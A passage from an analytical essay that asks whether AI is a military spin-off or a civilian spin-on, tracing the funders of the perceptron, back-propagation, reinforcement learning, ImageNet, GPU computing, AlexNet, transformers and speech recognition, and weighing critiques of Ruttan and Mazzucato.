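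This answers the suggestion that private firms would have done the same work just as quickly. It does not answer Brauer's question about the National Science Foundation, because the theory supports public funding of any kind. The history provides a better answer. In the 1950s and 1960s the foundation helped universities acquire computers but paid for little research on computing. Ruttan also observes that in the United States only agriculture and health have won lasting public support for developing commercial technology. A civilian agency could have paid for the internet, but American politics made it much easier to get the money through defence.

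According to Ruttan, military orders played only a minor part in the rise of Japan's computer industry, so a country could build one without relying mainly on the military. Japan's trade ministry supported the industry from 1960, and the industry took about 25 years to become fully competitive with the American one. However, Japan was trying to catch up with IBM, which is easier than going first, and IBM had gained much of its expertise through military contracts.

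Robert Higgs, an economic historian who is sceptical of government spending, raises two further objections in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth* (2006). The first is that Ruttan seems to have picked his six technologies because he already knew that the government had mattered in them, so they provide little evidence about technology in general. The second is that the scientists and money that went into military projects could have gone to other work. A narrative can show that a project had useful results, but not whether they were worth more than what the country gave up.

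The first objection limits how far the argument applies to AI, which is not one of the six technologies, but it does not affect Ruttan's claims about those six. On the second, Ruttan agrees that the "opportunity costs" were very heavy and says he is not defending military spending as an efficient way to develop commercial technology. Higgs has a strong point about whether the spending was wise, but that is a separate question from where the technology came from.

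Alberto Mingardi, an Italian writer on politics and economics, also objected in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that Mazzucato counts the unintended effects of government spending as policy successes, and that she relies too much on the United States in the twentieth century, when its government was spending heavily on defence. The internet partly supports his criticism. Ruttan reports that neither the network's sponsors at the Pentagon nor its designers expected personal and commercial email to become its main use.

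Other steps were deliberate. In the 1980s the Pentagon's communications agency set up a $20 million fund to help computer manufacturers install TCP/IP, the internet's common language, on their machines. By 1990 TCP/IP was available for virtually every computer on the American market. The Army's subsidies for transistor factories were also deliberate. These examples support Mazzucato's idea of shaping markets better than the iPhone does, because the officials involved set out to create an industry, even though they did not foresee the iPhone.

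Even if the critics were right on every point, AI would not be a spin-on, because that depends on what actually happened. If DARPA paid for CALO and Siri came out of it, Siri is a spin-off, even if somebody else would have built a voice assistant a few years later. The counterfactual matters for deciding how much credit the Pentagon deserves and whether governments should copy it.

### What the statistics add

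Economists have tried to measure the effect of public research money without relying on imagined alternative histories. Ruttan himself reports the older results, which are discouraging for his argument. Several careful studies, many by Frank Lichtenberg, found that military research brought very low returns and had no discernible effect on industrial productivity. Ruttan replies that such studies handle defence badly because the government is often the only customer and no market sets the price. They can also miss benefits that take decades to appear or that go to other firms.

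A narrower question is whether public research money replaces private research or encourages more of it. In a 2000 review by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, which Ruttan cites, about a third of the studies designed well enough to test this suggested that public money replaced private spending. The rest suggested that the two went together.

Studies of this kind are difficult because governments may give money to industries that were about to expand anyway. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tried to avoid this problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025) by using changes in defence research budgets, which rise and fall largely for political and military reasons, as in the American build-up after the attacks of September 2001. They used these changes to predict how much public research money each industry would receive, and then examined private research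 spending. Their data covered industries in many rich countries, along with individual French firms. On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

This is the best evidence that defence money makes a difference, since it compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without that money. It supports Ruttan and Mazzucato against the view that public research merely pushes out private research. But it averages across many industries and measures spending, so it cannot establish whether a particular invention, such as the internet or Siri, depended on the Pentagon.

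### A forecast that favours the spin-on view

Ruttan's forecast supports calling AI a spin-on, although his history is often used as evidence against doing so. He doubted that the military would be an important source of new general-purpose technologies over the next several decades unless a major war, or the threat of one, forced the government to mobilise. Since the Cold War the Pentagon had concentrated on shorter-term needs. Its purchases had become a smaller share of manufacturing, which was itself a shrinking part of the economy. He also expected technologies to move "from spin-off to spin-on" as they matured, with the armed forces taking more from civilian industry than they gave it.

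If he was right, the military should have played a much smaller part in the AI of the past two decades than in the computers of the 1950s. That is close to Knox's cautious version of the spin-on claim, which covers only the twenty-first century. Someone can accept Ruttan's account of the Cold War and still believe that today's AI is a civilian technology.

The rest of the forecast gives less support to the view that AI came from private companies. Ruttan did not expect firms to produce new general-purpose technologies without substantial public support, because many of the big corporate laboratories had given up basic research. Companies now build the leading AI models, so either he underestimated them or they built on earlier publicly funded research.

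Ruttan knew how easily a forecaster could miss such things. In his 2006 lecture, he admitted that in the mid-1970s he would have seen little commercial potential in the AI research that ARPA had been funding since the early 1960s. In 2008, when he discussed where the next general-purpose technologies might come from, he considered biotechnology, new sources of energy and nanotechnology, but not AI.

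## Who paid for deep learning, and why neither label fits it

Ruttan was not alone in overlooking AI in 2008. A student who took Princeton's AI course that autumn saw neural networks as a backwater, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Four years later, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with 85 per cent accuracy, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner, and the technology industry soon adopted the method.

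AlexNet combined ideas, data and chips that different sponsors had paid for over half a century. Researchers usually thank their funders in print, so many of these payments can be traced, though the acknowledgements rarely give amounts.

### Learning machines for the Navy and the Air Force

The oldest ingredient is the perceptron, a simple neural network for sorting patterns that Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. His team built a machine version, the Mark I, and first showed it to the public in June 1960. The Office of Naval Research and an Air Force development centre sponsored the machine, according to SNAC's archival record *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory*. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) also gives a Navy contract number. By 1963 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, was paying too.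 *Collected Technical Papers Volume 2* (Rosenblatt, 1963) lists an NSF grant beside a Navy contract.

Early networks of this kind had a single layer of adjustable connections, which limited what they could learn. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the training method that ALVINN later used and showed that a network's middle layers could learn useful patterns on their own. In one test, they trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two families, such as who was whose aunt, and it got the other four right. Some of its middle units had learned to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although neither was given in its input.

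The three researchers thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation. An earlier version of the work (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) named the Navy office's Personnel and Training Research Programs as the source of the contract, which suggests the office was more interested in how people learn than in weapons. The foundation was a private charity, but its money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, a company that had grown out of RAND and written software for the SAGE air-defence system. The Navy was not the only route to the method, since Yann LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States had found versions of it independently.

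The armed forces had a larger part in reinforcement learning, in which a program receives only a score for its actions and has to find better ones by trial and error. ALVINN, by contrast, learned by comparing its steering with the correct direction. The AI company DeepMind later used reinforcement learning in its Go-playing programs.

In this case a military scientist supplied the idea as well as the money. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the Air Force, suggested that each neuron seeks its own form of pleasure and avoids its own form of pain. Barto (2019) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* that the Air Force project at the University of Massachusetts began as a test of whether Klopf's hypothesis was new and worth pursuing. Andrew Barto joined it as a young researcher, and Richard Sutton followed as a graduate student.

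The contract ran from 1977 to 1980 under an Air Force avionics laboratory. The final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), describes the contract's purpose as finding out whether goal-seeking parts could make up machines that understand images, recognise speech and make decisions. The stated aim did not mention a weapon. The basic idea was not new, since Alan Turing had sketched a pleasure-pain machine in 1948 and Arthur Samuel's draughts program had learned by trial and error in the 1950s. But Barto and his colleagues found that AI researchers had since largely neglected this kind of learning, so the Air Force paid to revive it.

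Anderson (1986), a dissertation by another of Barto's students, lists three Air Force contracts and no civilian grant. Other sponsors followed. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) thanked both the Air Force and the NSF, and by then Sutton worked for the research arm of GTE, a telephone company. The NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* calls Barto an "NSF-funded researcher" and leaves out the Air Force. That description is accurate, but a reader who relied on it would think reinforcement learning had been a civilian project from the start.

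### Bank cheques, photographs and video games

Private industry paid for the type of network that AlexNet used. In 1988 LeCun joined Bell Laboratories, where he developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Banks used his system to read handwritten cheques, and at one point it handled more than a tenth of those deposited in the United States. This was a commercial technology, but it relied on back-propagation, and the Navy had helped pay for work on that training method.

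LeCun's networks did poorly on larger images, and most researchers lost interest. The work still had support in Canada, which a history of American funding alone would omit. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which draws on government money and private donations, started a programme under Hinton that brought LeCun together with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal.

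The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 and took it to Stanford in 2009. It grew to 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Li first planned to have students label the pictures, which would have taken more than 18 years. She finished in two by hiring people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The NSF says it supported Li with an early-career award, but this doesn't establish that it funded the whole project.

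The chips have a more disputed history. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many small calculations at once, which is useful for both drawing video games and training neural networks. Nvidia sold them to gamers, and in 2006 it announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use them for other work. Vashti Media's *Partners by design*, a 2026 essay, traces the AI boom to a DARPA grant that helped Ian Buck, then a Stanford graduate student, discover how to use GPUs for general computing before he joined Nvidia. The essay gives no source for the grant.

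Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, who also teaches at Stanford, gave a different account to the board that oversees the NSF. *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (Dally, 2025) lists the Energy Department as the funder of the Stanford project that produced Brook, a language for programming GPUs, and DARPA as the funder of earlier work on processing streams of data in parallel. DARPA may still have paid for some of Buck's research, but the report of a DARPA grant is at best incomplete. The Energy Department is itself hard to classify because it is a civilian agency that also looks after American nuclear weapons.

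Dally and Hanrahan go further, arguing that government-funded academic research "directly led to" GPU computing. Both men worked in this field at Stanford, so they know the history well but also have a stake in it. Nvidia's own spending mattered too. It invested heavily in CUDA when few customers wanted it, and its share price had fallen 70 per cent by the end of 2008. DARPA awarded $25 million to an Nvidia-led team in 2010 (NVIDIA 2010), but that was four years after CUDA, so the award cannot explain CUDA's origin.

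In 2012 Hinton and two Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, combined these pieces in AlexNet. They trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards, using a contest version of ImageNet with 1.4 million pictures. The design was close to that of LeCun's networks from the 1990s, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable connections, compared with 60,000 in one of LeCun's. Within months Google paid $44 million for the company the three had formed.

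Google then paid for the next major step. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, a network that learns which words in a passage are relevant to one another and can process them all at once. The chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based on it.

| Ingredient | Known payer or employer | Type of payer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, from the late 1950s | Navy and Air Force; NSF by 1963 | Military, then also civilian public |
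| Back-propagation paper, 1986 | Navy; System Development Foundation | Military and private |
| Barto and Sutton's reinforcement learning, from 1977 | Air Force; later also NSF and GTE | Military, then also civilian public and private |
| Convolutional networks, from 1988 | Bell Laboratories | Private |
| Canadian neural network programme, from 2004 | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Foreign public and private |
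| ImageNet, 2007–2009 | NSF, among others | Civilian public |
| General computing on GPUs, from 1997 | DARPA; Energy Department; Nvidia | Military, civilian public and private |
| AlexNet, 2012 | University of Toronto | Foreign public |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Private |

The military entries cluster in the early decades and the private ones become more common towards the end, which broadly fits Ruttan's forecast. But the private entries begin in the 1980s, and DARPA was still paying for neural networks in 2010.

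### DARPA's claim and the universities' claim

That year DARPA started a programme called Deep Learning. Military sensors were collecting more pictures, speech and text than analysts could handle, and the agency wanted networks that could sort this material with little human help. The programme supported researchers at Stanford, New York University, Pennsylvania State University, Berkeley and the University of Montreal. The results included networks that could analyse both images and sentences, and methods for telling apart the meanings of an ambiguous word.

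DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) says that the programme produced many of the techniques "at the foundation of the rise in AI". Some influence is plausible, because the universities it lists include New York University, where LeCun worked, and Montreal, where Bengio worked. But the programme mainly aimed to learn from unlabelled data and from far fewer examples. AlexNet, built at a university that isn't on DARPA's list, succeeded with more than a million labelled pictures. DARPA can fairly claim to have supported the field just before its breakthrough, but its claim to the breakthrough itself is weak.

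*How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, Pyati's 2026 article for the Association of American Universities, emphasises curiosity. It attributes the main advances to university research without "any clear military application in mind". It also acknowledges that Hinton, Rumelhart and their colleague James McClelland could not have made their discoveries without sustained support from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF.

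These statements are compatible, because a military agency can pay for research by people who are simply curious. The 1986 paper fits this description well. The Air Force's test of Klopf's hypothesis fits it less well, and DARPA's 2010 programme fits it least, because the programme's stated uses included automated surveillance. The association represents universities that depend on federal grants, so it has a reason to present their research as both driven by curiosity and useful to defence.

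### How speech recognition went back and forth

The history of speech recognition is easier to follow because some people moved between military and commercial work. It began in industry in the 1950s, when Bell Laboratories built systems that recognised spoken digits.

DARPA took up the problem on a larger scale in 1971. Lawrence Roberts, then head of IPTO, wanted a machine that understood 10,000 words from any speaker, and went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. His own advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. He committed $3 million a year for five years.

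The best result came from HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon program. According to *Who Paid for Computing Technology?* (Krzyzanowski, 2026), it recognised 1,011 words but ran 80 times slower than speech. HARPY may have met the target, but DARPA had not settled in advance how to test the systems. The researchers and the agency disagreed about whether the work had succeeded, and DARPA ended the research programme in 1976.

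Two of the students it had attracted were James and Janet Baker, who had become interested in speech at Rockefeller University and moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had the computers and the expertise. While most researchers were trying to give machines rules of grammar and knowledge of the subject being discussed, the Bakers relied on probabilities, such as how often one word follows another. Their method drew on existing mathematics, and the National Research Council reports that some scholars credit much of it to engineers and statisticians outside AI.

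The Bakers joined IBM in 1975. Their program there could handle 1,000 words but needed about an hour to decode a sentence. They wanted to sell something simpler sooner, so in 1979 they left for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which abandoned speech recognition less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems.

Dragon's early income came from custom projects, government research contracts and simple products. In 1986 it won the first of a series of DARPA contracts to develop recognition of continuous speech from any speaker. Four years later it released a dictation program for the public, but users had to pause between words. In 1993 a federal programme gave Dragon and a chip company an award to develop speech recognition for desktop and hand-held computers. The disk-drive maker Seagate bought a quarter of Dragon's shares, which paid for more engineers and sales staff.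 In July 1997 Dragon launched NaturallySpeaking, which took dictation at a normal pace with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a rival the next month, and the two products together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

DARPA also influenced organizations it was not paying. When it returned to speech research in 1984 as part of the SCI, it agreed on the tests in advance and worked with the government's standards bureau to compare systems every year. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory took part, and participants quickly copied whatever worked best. Krzyzanowski thinks these tests did more than any single algorithm to bring about today's dictation software. The National Research Council adds that they may have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried.

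Military users also benefited from devices that DARPA supplied in Bosnia, which translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian. By then the technology had passed through a telephone company's laboratory, a defence programme, IBM, Exxon and a start-up with federal and private backers.

### Why the answer keeps changing

Dragon's 1997 program is a spin-off if its history begins with DARPA's 1971 project. If it begins at Bell Laboratories in the 1950s, DARPA was adopting a problem that a private company had already worked on, and the phrase translators in Bosnia look more like a spin-on. The label for deep learning also depends on where its history starts. Starting with the perceptron places its origin with the Navy, while starting with AlexNet places it at a Canadian university, from which the work moved almost at once to Google.

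Which label fits depends on the component as much as the date. Nvidia's gaming chips are a good example of a spin-on, like the Japanese camera sensors of the 1980s. Barto and Sutton's form of reinforcement learning is closer to a spin-off. Today's models often use both, so neither label fits every part.

Even a single component can be classified in more than one way. The Air Force paid for Barto and Sutton's first project, a university carried it out, and its stated purpose was to study machines that could see, listen and decide, which soldiers and civilians both want. The project was military by funding but academic by place of work. Purpose is the natural test for "spin-off", but it is the hardest to establish because the funder and the researcher may want different things.

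Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined this mixture of purposes in Pentagon calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They assembled 7,187 documents, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely. One fellowship offered money for research "without specific applications" in mind but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing suggested it could help aim artillery.

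Widder and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon and academic researchers enlist each other. The military gets its ideas of what is possible from the researchers, who describe their work in terms the military will fund. On this view it makes little sense to ask which side a technology started on, because both helped to set the agenda. But a call for proposals shows what an agency hopes to fund, not what researchers go on to do, a limit the paper acknowledges in part. Allen Newell recalled taking ARPA's money and doing as he liked, which suggests how large that gap can be.

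Other scholars had already questioned the division between military and civilian technology. John Alic, who later reviewed the history of the SCI, wrote *Beyond Spinoff* (1992) with four co-authors, including the future defence secretary Ashton Carter. They argued that spin-off had never been as automatic or as cheap as its admirers supposed, and that governments should plan for military and commercial technology together. In *America Inc.?* (2014), the political scientist Linda Weiss attributed American innovation to public-private hybrids such as In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund. The SCI fits her description because Robert Kahn wanted it to strengthen the computer industry as well as the armed forces.

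The Vashti Media essay replaces the two labels with a cycle in which the military funds research, companies refine it by selling it to consumers, the armed forces adopt the result, and companies sell the improved version again. Its best example is Palantir, which built on PayPal's fraud-detection software, developed it for intelligence and military users, and later sold a related product to Britain's health service. The cycle fits these later steps better than the first one, because the essay can trace PayPal's software to the military only through the microchips it ran on, and almost any program would count as military by that standard.

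Defenders of the older terms can reply that a technology's early origins matter less to a defence official than who is ahead now. Krzyzanowski reports that the federal share of American research and development fell from 67 per cent in 1964 to 18 per cent in 2023, mostly because private research grew. DARPA says that large technology companies have built deep learning into their services and that the technology has entered the supply chain for military systems. "Spin-on" fairly describes how the Pentagon obtained Claude, and it draws attention to a dependence on private companies that can be easier to miss when the process is called a hybrid or a cycle.

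This reply works best when the label is applied to a specific product at a specific date. Stowsky's definition allows this because it does not require the technology to have always been civilian. A transformer model that the Army buys from Google can be a spin-on even though the Navy helped pay for research on the method used to train it.
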